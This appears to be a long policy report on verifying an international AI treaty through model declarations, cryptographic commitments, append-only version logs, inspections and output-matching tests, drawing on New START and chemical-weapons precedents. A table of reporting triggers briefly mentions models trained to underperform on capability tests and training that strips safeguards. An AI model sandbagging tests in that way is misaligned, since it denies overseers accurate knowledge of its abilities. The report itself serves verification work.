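Libya did not say where the weapons came from. The U.S. Department of State believes that Iran supplied them in 1987, during Libya's war with Chad. If so, both countries should have declared the transfer, and neither did, so comparing their records could not have exposed it.

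North Korea's first declaration failed for a different reason. In May 1992 it reported to the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sent wipes from surfaces in the laboratory and samples of the plutonium and waste for analysis.

Fresh plutonium contains the isotope plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when someone last purified it. Nearly 5 percent of the plutonium-241 becomes americium after one year, and about 9 percent after two. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions between 1989 and 1991. The waste and the declared plutonium also did not match, which suggested that more plutonium existed.

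The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States froze its reactor program in 1994 but collapsed within a decade. Outsiders never established how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1992, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Why completeness is harder

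If a government declares 50 sites and inspectors visit all of them without finding an error, the inspectors have confirmed that the declared entries are correct. They have learned almost nothing about whether a fifty-first site exists, because they only visited sites on the list.

Inspectors therefore need evidence from outside the list. In Syria it came from chemical traces, attacks, and finally a new government that opened its archives. Libya's omission also came to light only after a change of government. Burma declared in 2015 that it had no chemical weapons or plants, but in 2020 American officials showed Burmese counterparts photographs of a 1980s plant near Tonbo, including one of workers filling an aerial bomb with mustard agent. Burma's military never admitted to the program, and the talks stopped after it seized power in 2021.

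North Korea is the most encouraging case for inspectors, because declared material led them to undeclared material. The americium in the laboratory's plutonium gave them evidence of its history that North Korea could not alter. Inspectors can more easily test whether a declaration is complete if its entries are linked in this way to things outside it. For AI models, the most promising links are ancestry and computing power. If a listed model descends from one that is missing from the list, or if a developer's declared models account for only half its chip time, inspectors have a reason to look further. Both clues are weaker than americium, because a developer can invent an ancestor or misreport how it used its chips.

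### What a first list of models could contain

Some developers already prepare much of the information a treaty would need. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that companies can use to meet their duties under the AI Act. The form has fields for the model's unique name and for evidence of its authenticity, such as a secure hash. The comparison below sets the form's fields beside those a treaty might want.

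| Possible treaty field | On the EU form? | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's legal name | Yes | Company records |
| Unique model name and versions | Yes | Compare with the products on sale |
| Hash of the model's files | Only as one kind of evidence, where available | Recompute it from the files |
| Parent model | Yes, if the model modifies an earlier one | Compare the two sets of weights |
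| Architecture and number of weights | Yes | Read the files |
| Training compute | Yes | Compute accounting |
| Release date | Yes | Public announcements |
| Sites that store or run the weights | No | Visit the sites |
| Internal use before release | No | Server logs and staff interviews |

The form suggests a hash if the developer distributes the model's files, and a web address if it offers the model as a service. A web address, like a product name, is not tied to particular weights. A treaty would most need a hash for models offered as a service, and it could require one for every model, whether or not anyone outside the company receives the files.

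European developers keep these forms up to date and give them to regulators on request, rather than sending them to a central register. Regulators therefore have to know a model exists before they can ask about it. The forms cover only models on the EU market, which leaves out any that a company uses only internally.

China has a register of generative AI services. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public services capable of influencing opinion have had to file them with the authorities and pass a security assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes each service's name, company, filing number and date, and apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use. The list had 302 services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later. As with a missile's serial number, anyone who sees a filing number can look it up, but the number identifies a service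 rather than a set of weights. The filing focuses on the content the service might produce, and the register omits models that the public cannot use.

In the United States, California's SB 53 requires transparency reports that give a model's release date, intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using such models internally. Those summaries come closer to covering unreleased models than the European or Chinese filings do, but they describe risks and do not list the models. Congress had passed no equivalent by early December 2026. The newsletter Transformer reported that three leading proposals would each set up a federal regulator able to block dangerous models, and that one of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. A regulator would need a description of each model to approve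 it, so that bill could lead to something like a national list of models.

An earlier design avoided the problem of a baseline by setting its entry threshold above the models then in use, so developers would not have had to list anything they had already released. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that each government register frontier models before their public release. The fields included size, training compute, the source of the training data, security standards and test results. Developers would have reviewed their entries twice a year. To limit paperwork, they could have grouped models into families and kept details only for the most capable ones.

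Leaving out older models was a sensible way to start a national register, but rivals would find it less reassuring. New START's database covered missiles that were decades old, because an old missile can still destroy a city. An AI model loses its commercial value quickly, but its weights may remain useful for hacking or as a starting point for further training. If a treaty exempted models made before it entered into force, developers would also have a strong reason to finish training their most sensitive models just before that date.

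### Committing to a list without showing it

Governments might accept a duty to list their models but refuse to give the list to a rival. Fetter and Garwin addressed the same problem for tanks in 1989. A roster showing which tanks each zone could hold would help inspectors, but it would also reveal how an army had arranged its forces. They suggested leaving the roster with a neutral judge who would keep it secret and answer only "yes" or "no" to questions such as "Is tank number 1197 allowed in zone 11?" They added that cryptography could replace the judge.

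Standard methods now make that fairly easy. A government could commit to its list of models as follows:

1. It writes an entry for each model, with the fields that the treaty requires.
2. It adds a long random number to each entry and keeps that number secret.
3. It computes a hash of each entry together with its random number, and gives only these hashes to the other side.
4. When an inspector later asks about a model, the government hands over that model's entry and random number. The inspector computes the hash again and looks for it among those filed at the start.

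The hashes reveal nothing about the entries, and the government cannot change an entry afterwards without the hash failing to match. Each entry needs a long random number to prevent others from guessing its contents. If an entry contained only a known model's name, one of 50 data centers, one of eight size ranges and a date within a year, there would be 146,000 possible entries. A laptop could hash them all in about a second and see which one matched. The random number also stops a government that has stolen a model from using the list to confirm its copy.

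The number of hashes would still show how many models a country had. The government could hide this by padding the list to a fixed length with dummy entries, each a hash of the word "empty" and a random number. It could not later pass off a dummy as a real model, because the hash would not match.

The government could also reduce the whole list to one short string. With 1,024 entries, a program hashes the entries in pairs to get 512 new hashes, pairs those to get 256, and continues until one hash remains after ten rounds. The government hands over only that final hash. To reveal one entry, it gives an inspector the entry, its random number and the ten other hashes needed to recalculate the final hash. The other 1,023 entries stay secret.

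Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a scheme of this kind in 2019 for North Korea, which might be willing to commit to a full list of its nuclear sites long before it was willing to reveal them. It could then reveal the list in steps as negotiations advanced, and the other side would know that the list had not changed.

A government could still abuse a committed list by filing two entries for the same model, one declaring a large training run and the other a small one, and opening whichever suited it. A human judge who had read the whole list would notice the duplicate. The parties could discourage double filing by opening a random sample of entries each year, though the sample might miss the pair.

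Cryptography also cannot show that the list is complete. If Assad's government had filed its 2013 declaration as hashes, the declaration would still have left out the same bombs. A committed list does prevent a government from claiming, after inspectors find an undeclared model, that the model was on the list from the beginning.

### Old checkpoints, secret models and reasons to leave things out

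Old checkpoints could make the first declaration unmanageable. A developer that saved its weights every two hours would produce 1,080 checkpoints in a single 90-day training run. Most would be of no interest, and the developer would already have deleted many of them. The parties could ask developers to list individually the final checkpoint of each run above a certain size and any checkpoint that people had put to use. Developers could declare the rest in bulk, by site and total storage, much as governments declare chemicals.

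The convention's treatment of old transfers offers a precedent for missing records. A developer may not know what happened to every copy of a model trained years ago, perhaps by a company it has since bought. It could declare what it knew and explain the gaps. Inspectors would have to judge whether the gaps were honest, which would be easier if developers had to stop deleting weights and training records while they prepared their lists. The convention's freeze on moving weapons served a similar purpose.

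Military models are a harder case. New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention covered military stockpiles directly, so a government that joined accepted that it would have to declare them to the other parties. An AI treaty would start with companies' models, and a defense ministry might insist that its own be exempt. That exemption could defeat the treaty's purpose, because a ministry can take a declared commercial model, train it further on secret data and run it on a closed network. The new weights would have a different hash, which would not appear in the declaration.

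New START's treatment of submarines in shipyards suggests a compromise in which a government lists an item but limits access to it. A ministry could file committed entries for its models and reveal only one field, such as the parent model or the range of training compute. Rivals would learn that a secret model existed and roughly how large it was. They would have to take the entry largely on trust, since no ministry is likely to let foreign inspectors near the weights.

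Governments and companies would also have ordinary reasons to leave models out. A full declaration would have required Assad's government to give up chemical weapons it later used, and Iran to admit arming Libya. A developer might omit a model to hide its use of stolen data or a competitor's work, or to avoid inspections. Some omissions would deceive the developer's own government as well as foreign ones.

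The parties could encourage honesty by allowing an initial period, perhaps a year, in which anyone could add a forgotten model without penalty. Libya's new authorities were not punished when they declared the shells the old government had hidden. But Syria showed that a government can use amendments to admit only what inspectors have already found. A treaty could therefore pardon corrections made before anyone asked about the model, and treat those made after an inspector's visit as possible violations.

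## Keeping the declaration up to date

A baseline declaration starts to go out of date immediately. New START's first database described both arsenals as of 5 February 2011, but the parties had until 22 March to hand it over, so some entries could be six weeks old when received. A treaty therefore needs rules on which changes to report, how quickly to report them, and how often to replace the whole list.

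### One missile's messages

The table follows an invented Russian missile, number 4107, through New START's notifications, under the rules in the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

| Event | When Russia had to report it | What the United States learned |
|---|---|---|
| The missile leaves the factory | At least 48 hours beforehand | Its type and number, and the plant's name and coordinates |
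| It arrives in storage at a missile base | Within five days | The base holds one more missile that is not on a launcher |
| A crew loads it into a silo | Within five days | The missile and the silo both count as deployed |
| A crew takes it out for maintenance | Within five days | Neither counts as deployed |
| A crew test-launches it | Before the launch, under a separate 1988 agreement, and again within five days | Missile 4107 has left the account |

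The factory notice had to come in advance so that the United States could use satellites to watch the missile leave. The five-day messages could follow the event because they were meant to keep the database correct. Each had to give the other side enough detail to update its own copy, including the missile's identifier, the date and the coordinates.

Twice a year, the two sides also replaced the entire database. Each side had 30 days after 1 March and 1 September to send data describing its forces on that date.

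The parties left warhead numbers out of the five-day messages and updated them only at the six-monthly exchange, when each side gave its overall total, separate totals for land-based and submarine-launched missiles, and a figure for each base open to inspection. This was plausibly because reporting every change of load would have shown a rival, almost immediately, which missiles were the most heavily armed. The other messages still gave some clues, since moving a missile into storage removed its warheads from the deployed total.

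The drafters also had to decide how to treat short trips. A country reported a bomber's visit to another location only if it lasted more than 24 hours, and sent a second message when the visit ended. When Russia took a missile to its leased test range in Kazakhstan, it reported the move, but the missile remained listed at the base it had left. An AI treaty would need similar rules for a developer that loads a model's weights onto rented chips abroad for a weekend.

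### What a running record adds

Two snapshots show only what a country had on those two days. Suppose a base listed 50 missiles on 1 March and 50 on 1 September. The same missiles may have stayed there throughout, or the owner may have replaced half of them. If the country also sends a message about each change, an inspector who arrives on 12 June knows which identifiers should be there that day. If a satellite photographs a missile on the move and no message follows within five days, the photograph is evidence of a violation.

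The messages also made New START's six-monthly snapshots easier to check. If the base started with 50 missiles, and messages reported seven departures and four arrivals, the September list should show 47. If it shows 48, one side has missed or mistyped a message, or the owner has hidden a movement.

Snapshots can also mislead anyone who doesn't see the messages about individual changes. Between September 2020 and March 2021 the number of deployed American warheads fell by 100, which could look like disarmament. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021) attributes the fall to launchers going in and out of maintenance. Russia could see this from the messages it received about each launcher's change of status.

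The Federation counted 21,727 notifications by spring 2021. The total had reached 25,449 by 1 February 2023, four weeks before Russia stopped sending them, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal digest. Together, the two countries sent an average of nearly six a day over 12 years. The pandemic had stopped inspections, so their total was 328 on both dates, and the countries exchanged more than 3,700 notifications without on-site inspections to check them.

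### The Chemical Weapons Convention's yearly cycle

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention report mostly by calendar. For plants that handle Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, the OPCW's handbook gives three deadlines:

- **Past activities:** within 90 days after the year ends, or about 31 March.
- **Planned activities:** at least 60 days before the year begins, or about 2 November.
- **Additions to the plan:** at least five days before the new activity starts.

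Suppose a plant expects to make 80 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in 2027. Its government declares this by early November 2026. If the plant takes an order in June for an above-threshold amount of a second Schedule 3 chemical, the government has to report the planned production five days before it begins. By the end of March 2028, the government reports what the plant made, and the OPCW can compare that with the plan.

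Governments do not have to declare planned activities at the other organic-chemical plants, by far the largest group, and only update the list of these plants once a year. The rules are stricter for Schedule 1 chemicals, and under the convention's Verification Annex the sending and receiving governments generally both have to report a transfer at least 30 days before it takes place.

A Schedule 2 plant stays on the list if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three years, so its owner cannot remove it by pausing production for a year. Governments often overlook this rule. The handbook names missing declarations for plants that have fallen below the threshold as a common problem, along with late reports of added plants.

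The two treaties used different schedules because they tracked different things. A missile's location matters and can change in an afternoon. For an industrial chemical, the useful figure is usually the total for the year, which means little until the year is over. AI development includes both kinds of activity. A developer plans a large training run months ahead, so it could declare the run in a yearly plan and give five days' notice of any additions. A release happens on a single day, so it is better reported in a separate message.

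### How the updates stopped

In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections because of the pandemic, but they kept exchanging messages and data. The United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause, and in August it announced an inspection. Russia responded by "temporarily" exempting all its facilities, arguing that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from flying to the United States. The United States replied that the treaty allowed exemptions only for particular problems at particular sites. In November Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission in Cairo shortly before it was due to begin.

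President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation. A week later Russia notified Washington and stopped sending the treaty's data and notifications. It promised to respect the numerical limits and to keep giving notice of missile launches.

The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded with measures that the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes as proportionate and reversible. In March it withheld its own six-monthly update. On 1 June it also began withholding notifications, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and stopped providing telemetry, the flight data that a missile transmits during a test. The measures were meant to bring Russia back into compliance, but Russia did not resume its updates.

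In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By the end of those six months, the United States had declined to hold talks under the conditions at the time, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

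There was still no replacement by 5 December, when Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told a forum in Doha that returning to the old agreements would hardly be useful (Kommersant, *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США*, 2026). The United States still wants China included, while Russia wants any talks to take account of British and French weapons. Lavrov gave no date for a round of negotiations (Савенко, *Лавров назвал главное разногласие в ядерном диалоге России и США*, 2026).

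### What each side could still see

Russia's last full declaration covered its forces as of 1 September 2022. It listed 540 deployed missiles and bombers, a total of 759 launchers and bombers, and 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. By the time the treaty expired, the American record of individual Russian missiles was almost three years old, and the warhead total was older.

American satellites could still watch silos, submarine bases and airfields. In its report on 2024, the U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but judged that it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of the year. A satellite cannot count the warheads inside a closed missile, and the United States no longer had a declared figure to start from. The department said that restoring the messages and inspections would have reduced this uncertainty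 but not removed it.

Russia could learn somewhat more from public sources. In May 2023 the United States published its March totals: 662 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,419 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. The State Department's annual reports to Congress also described the missiles the United States had removed. But the published totals were only a small part of the withheld database, and they did not show where individual missiles were.

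Some messages did not depend on New START, so they continued after Russia suspended its participation. In June 2023 the United States was still giving notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement and of large bomber exercises under a 1989 agreement. The parties to an AI treaty could likewise put their most important message, perhaps a warning that someone had stolen the weights of a powerful model, in a separate agreement, so that a dispute over the main treaty would be less likely to stop it.

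Declarations also go out of date faster for AI models than for missiles. Most of the missiles that Russia listed in 2022 probably still existed in 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. At that pace, a list of AI models three years out of date would omit nearly everything that leading developers now offer.

### How often models change

Anthropic launched at least six named Claude models between late July and early December 2026, or about one every three weeks. It released Opus 5 on 24 July (Anthropic, 2026, release notes for its apps), followed by Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, and then Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026, later notes). It also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Platform release notes*).

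OpenAI released models at a similar pace. GPT-5.5 reached ChatGPT on 23 April, according to the Urdu edition of OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol became available to software developers on 18 November, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) on Releasebot, a site that collects release notes.

Names are a poor guide to what has changed, however. Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers it only to organizations it has verified, so both names may refer to the same model. One name can also cover different models or versions. OpenAI (2026) updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February to improve its style and quality, but kept the name. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it had a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer questions on some topics.

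Developers can change a model in several ways without announcing it:

- **Further training and compression** both produce a new hash, though a careful developer tries to keep a compressed model's behavior nearly the same.
- **An adapter** leaves the original weights file and its hash untouched.
- **Instructions** are text that the developer puts in front of each conversation, for example to set the model's tone or tell it what to refuse. An engineer can rewrite them in minutes, and no weights change.

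A user who notices that a chatbot has become more cautious usually can't tell which of these happened. An inspector with only the hash of the weights would miss the last one.

### What should trigger a new entry

A treaty has to specify which changes oblige a developer to report. There are at least five possible triggers.

| Trigger | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Every change to the weights | New instructions, tools and filters | Constant reporting, mostly of changes that do not matter |
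| Every release | Models used only inside the company, and updates that keep the old name | Little, but developers decide what counts as a release |
| A compute threshold | Cheap changes, such as training that removes safeguards | Little, if developers keep reliable records of chip time |
| A capability threshold | Abilities that no test covers, and models trained to do badly on the tests | Testing after every significant change |
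| A fixed calendar | Anything that appears and disappears between two dates | Little, and the work is predictable |

Reporting every change to the weights would be the closest equivalent of New START's five-day messages, but it would produce far more messages. If a developer saved a checkpoint every two hours, a single training run would produce 12 a day, twice as many as the United States and Russia together sent about their entire strategic forces. Officials would soon stop reading them, and a developer could hide an important message among thousands of trivial ones.

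Requiring a company to update its declaration when it releases a model produces a short list that outsiders can compare with the products on sale. To cover internal use as well, the requirement would have to apply whenever people begin to use a model for ordinary work, inside or outside the company.

A compute threshold is useful for changes that involve a lot of training, but the parties should apply it to the running total across updates. Suppose a developer makes four updates, each using 10 percent of the compute that trained the original model. None reaches the one-third mark that the European Commission applies to companies that modify someone else's model, but together they come to 40 percent. If the count restarted after each update, the developer could keep retraining indefinitely without making a new entry.

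A capability threshold could trigger a report when a change takes little compute but has large effects. But it requires the most work of any trigger, because the developer has to test a version before it knows whether to report it. Governments would also have to agree on the tests and replace them once models could pass them all.

Updating the declaration on fixed dates can leave new models off it for months. Under New START's schedule, a list accurate on 1 September and filed on 30 September would have left out Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic had launched two days before the filing. The next full list would not have been due until the end of March 2027. A developer could also time its releases for just after the cut-off.

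New START used different triggers for different updates. It required advance notice before missiles left the factory, a message within five days of a move, and warhead updates on a fixed schedule. An AI treaty could likewise require a short message within five days of a model's first ordinary use, a full new entry when accumulated compute or test scores crossed a threshold, and a complete list every six months. Developers could log minor changes in a record that inspectors may consult.

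Advance notice is more intrusive because it reveals a company's plans, and it makes most sense for events that are hard to reverse. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case, since nobody can take them back. Starting a very large training run is another possibility, because the other side might be able to observe the data center, much as the United States could watch a Russian missile leave its factory.

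### A log that links each version to its parent

The record of minor changes could be an append-only log, which the developer, like Apple with its server software, could extend but not secretly alter. It could work as follows:

1. When the developer makes a new version, it computes a hash that covers all the model's files.
2. It writes a log entry with this hash, the hash of the parent version, the date, the kind of change and the compute used.
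3. It adds the hash of the previous log entry, then computes a hash of the whole new entry.
4. Once a week, it sends the hash of its latest entry to the treaty's other parties and keeps the log itself private.

Each entry's hash depends on the entry before it, so a developer that secretly edited entry 40 would change the hashes of entry 41 and every later entry. Another government that already held the hash of entry 60 could ask to see the log, recompute the chain, and find that the result no longer matched.

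An entry has two links. One points to the previous entry and fixes the order in which the developer made the entries. The other points to the version's parent, which is the model it was developed from. The entry before number 60 is always number 59, but version 60 might be a retrained copy of version 12. If a developer trained a model on another model's answers, the entry could name that model as well. An inspector could follow the parent links back and add up the compute used for all of a version's ancestors, as a cumulative threshold requires.

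A developer can also correct a mistake without erasing it, by adding an entry that refers to the faulty one. Similarly, a government amending a declaration under the convention sends a replacement page, preferably with the changes underlined. If an inspection led to the correction, the government's letter should give the inspection's code. Inspectors could likewise use the log to see whether a developer had found a mistake itself or admitted it only after others discovered it.

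Even a weekly hash could reveal information, since an unchanged hash would show that the developer had made no new versions. The developer could avoid this by adding a dummy entry in weeks with no new versions. It could also try to deceive the other parties by keeping two logs and sending them different hashes, but they could expose this by comparing the hashes.

Like a committed list of models, the log cannot show that every version is in it, and a developer could still name a false parent.

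### Rules that have to change as well

European rules already combine several of these triggers. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to update a model's documentation when relevant details change, and to keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. Developers of the most advanced models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also write a report on each model's risks and revise it if they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. The code's examples of changes that could undermine that case include further training, new tools and more computing time for each answer, so the duty can apply even when the weights stay the same. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the revision before customers get the new version.

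For a company's most capable models, the code also requires an updated report at least every six months, the same interval as under New START. A company can skip it if, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. As a model for a treaty, these rules are useful but have two weaknesses. The developer decides whether its safety case still holds, and the report goes to the EU's AI Office, a regulator rather than a rival government.

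Andersson Sundén and colleagues object that AI changes so fast that inspection protocols would need continuous revision. This objection applies less to updating a declaration's entries. New START's parties handled about 2,000 notifications a year because the format stayed the same, and software could automatically produce most of the entries in a log of models.

The objection is much stronger against the rules that determine what developers report. A compute threshold chosen in 2026 might cover too many models by 2028, or miss the important ones because developers had learned to train capable models with less compute. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 22 years to amend its schedules for the first time, which would be far too slow for AI. New START had a faster method for small changes. Its joint commission modified the protocol's procedure for choosing which missile tests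 the parties would share flight data from, and the treaty allowed the parties to agree on further categories of data.

An AI treaty could give a similar commission the power to adjust thresholds, tests and fields once a year, within limits set out in the main text. But the commission would have to keep meeting. New START's commission held no sessions after Russia refused to attend in 2022, so the parties had no way to update the rules even before they stopped updating the data.

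## Checking a declaration and settling mismatches

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year to check a database that covered hundreds of missiles and bombers. Up to ten could be Type One inspections, at bases for deployed missiles, submarines and bombers. Up to eight could be Type Two inspections, at places such as storage sites, repair plants and test ranges. American and Russian teams had completed 328 inspections when the pandemic halted the visits in 2020.

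### One inspection, step by step

Suppose an American team visits a Russian missile base. Under the rules in the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the visit goes like this:

1. **Notice.** The United States tells Russia at least 32 hours ahead when the team, of no more than ten inspectors, will land at one of two agreed airports. Each airport serves its own group of sites, so Russia can narrow down the destination but does not know it.
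2. **Choice of base.** Within four hours of landing, the team leader names the base in writing. Russia then has one hour to freeze it. After that, nobody may take away a missile or any container large enough to hold one, open a silo door, or start adding or removing warheads.
3. **Chance to switch.** An escort tells the team how many of the base's deployed missiles are there. If it is fewer than half, the team may choose another base or go home without using up an inspection.
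4. **Briefing.** Russia has 24 hours to bring the team to the base. There, an escort hands over written figures, including the number of warheads on each deployed missile.
5. **Choice of missile.** Only now does the leader pick one deployed missile for a warhead count. The leader may also pick one launcher that Russia has declared empty.
6. **Count.** At a silo, the inspectors confirm with a satellite receiver that they are at the right one. They watch its rim, normally from no more than 50 meters away, while the crew opens it. The crew may prepare the missile's front section out of sight and put a cover over each re-entry vehicle. The inspectors, who have already seen the covers, then count the covered objects.
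7. **Identifiers.** The inspectors read the identifiers that the rules let them see and compare them with the database.
8. **Report.** Both sides sign a report in English and Russian. The inspectors may record doubts in it, and the hosts may add explanations.

The order of these steps makes cheating harder. Russia declares how many warheads each missile carries before it knows which missile the team will choose. Removing an extra warhead after that would mean opening the silo, which the freeze forbids. Russia could start removing extra warheads during the 32 hours' notice, but it would have to do so at every base the team might visit, in view of American satellites.

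The rules also limit what inspectors can learn by accident. Inspectors may talk to the base's staff only through the escort, and only the hosts may take photographs, at the inspectors' request. If Russia says an object on the missile is not a warhead, the two sides can test this with a neutron detector. They measure the natural background at least 50 meters from any missile and then take a reading close to the object. The reading shows whether the object is nuclear without revealing its design.

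### Why a few random checks deter cheating

Suppose a declaration lists N items, m of which are false, and inspectors check n of them at random. The chance that they find at least one false item is:

1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no false items. In the earlier example of 400 missiles, 40 of them overloaded, ten checks give a 66 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile. The earlier figure of 65 percent allowed inspectors to pick the same missile twice. With 4,000 missiles and 400 overloaded, the result is almost the same. The chance depends mainly on the number of checks and the share of false entries, so a longer list does not need many more inspections.

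If only four of the 400 missiles carried extra warheads, ten checks a year would have about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one. Over ten years, the chance would reach 64 percent. Inspections can therefore deter cheating even when each one will probably find nothing. Four overloaded missiles add little to a force of 400, and the government would risk public proof that it had cheated.

Random checks can work even without a list. In 1989 Fetter and Garwin imagined that a government had hidden 100 untagged missiles in a large deployment area. Each inspection covered 1 percent of the area, and inspectors had a 20 percent chance of spotting each missile there. One visit would have only a 0.2 percent chance of finding a particular missile, but about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one of the 100. Four visits a year would raise that to 80 percent within two years,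 regardless of how many legal missiles the treaty allowed.

Sampling is much less likely to catch a violation that needs only one item. If one entry in 400 is false, ten random checks have a 2.5 percent chance of finding it. An undeclared copy of a model's weights is this kind of violation. A forbidden training run would be easier to catch because it occupies many chips for weeks, so a developer would have to falsify many records to hide it.

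### Two questions about an AI declaration

Baker and colleagues ask whether declared computing is what the developer says it is and whether any computing is undeclared, and they split each question into two parts. To check declared work, inspectors need to know that the models and their answers were produced as claimed and that the models have the properties the rules require. To check for undeclared work, inspectors need to account for all the computing at known data centers and rule out hidden ones.

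| Question | Method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the declared use true? | Chips that report which weights are loaded | Some security features are on sale, but may not withstand a determined government |
| Is the declared use true? | Re-running a sample of the work | Works in tests; a treaty would need a computing site that both sides trust |
| Is the declared use true? | Statistical tests of a service's answers | Usable now if the inspector has a trusted version for comparison |
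| Is anything undeclared? | Network taps | Designed, not yet built |
| Is anything undeclared? | Power sensors | Laboratory tests on individual chips |
| Is anything undeclared? | Counting chips at declared sites | Possible now, given access |
| Is anything undeclared? | Satellites and other intelligence | In use; weak against small sites |
| Is anything undeclared? | Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start soon; effectiveness unknown |

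### Checking declared work

An inspector could use a chip's own security features to check which model it is running. Some AI chips already support confidential computing, a sealed mode that protects programs from the machine's owner. A program in this mode could compute a hash of the model's weights as it loaded them, and the chip could sign the hash with a secret key stored inside it. The inspector would then compare the signed hash with the declaration. Scher and Thiergart suggest using the same method to show that the model a company deployed is the one a government tested.

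The weak point is the chip itself, because an owner who extracted the key could sign anything. Rivals would also have to trust the chip's maker, as they would with Apple's servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single technique for detecting hidden tampering in chips is good enough against a highly capable opponent. Software updates can't repair such tampering, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments may have to replace chips already in use.

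Re-running some of the work avoids relying on the developer's chips, but the results may not match. Tiny rounding differences build up, so the same model often gives different answers to the same question. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a large open model answered one prompt 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off and still produced 80 different answers.

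Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the random choices. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually with some controlled randomness. If the company and the inspector use the same random seed, the inspector can predict nearly every token. In their tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched, so a 300-token answer from the declared model would contain about six mismatches at most. The inspector's software also scores how far each mismatch is from the expected token.

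This was enough to detect, within 300 tokens, that a model had been swapped for a heavily compressed version. The test's accuracy score was above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different chips. The inspector also needs less computing time than the developer, since checking a finished answer is typically three to five times faster than writing one.

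Under a treaty, it is hard to find a place to do the re-running. The inspector needs the weights and some of the customers' questions, and the developer will not send either to a foreign government. The two sides would need a data center that both consider secure, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". When the check re-runs part of a training run, a developer could also design its code and data to pass while hiding something else. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among the unsolved research problems.

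Statistical tests need no access to the developer's machines. An inspector sends questions to a service like any other customer and compares the answers with those of a reference model. Researchers built these tests to catch resellers who charge for an expensive model and secretly use a cheap one:

- An early test used about ten answers per question. In the median case it detected a change 77.4 percent of the time, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services.
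- The method in *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the edge of what a model knows, where different models tend to give different answers. Across 16 services it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.
- Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tested 26 honest services, and their test met its standard for false alarms on all of them. When a service answered only 10 percent of requests with a different model, a few hundred requests were enough to notice. The requests cost cents.

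These results are encouraging, but the tests assume that someone honest can supply the reference. A customer who suspects a reseller can compare its answers with those from the developer's own service. Under a treaty the developer is the suspect, so the inspector would have to run the declared weights at a trusted site. *From Models to Services* notes that without those weights, an inspector can only compare a service with its own past answers. That would still help enforce a duty to report updates, because an inspector could spot an unreported change. Inspectors cannot test a model that a company uses only internally unless the company gives them access.

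Cryptographic proofs could show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing the weights, but one method described by Karvonen and colleagues would need about 18 days to produce the proof for a 2,000-token answer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a newer method meant to leave a commercial service's normal computing unchanged.

### Looking for undeclared work at known data centers

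Even if every declared answer is genuine, a data center may also be doing undeclared work. Compute accounting can reveal unexplained chip time, but it relies on the operator's figures, so inspectors need evidence of their own.

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting taps on every cable between a data center and the outside world. A device at each tap would hash all the traffic and give inspectors only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. The inspectors would later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to provide the matching data at a secure facility. Re-running the declared model there would show whether it had produced the data. If 0.1 percent of the records were misreported, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one, however many records there were.

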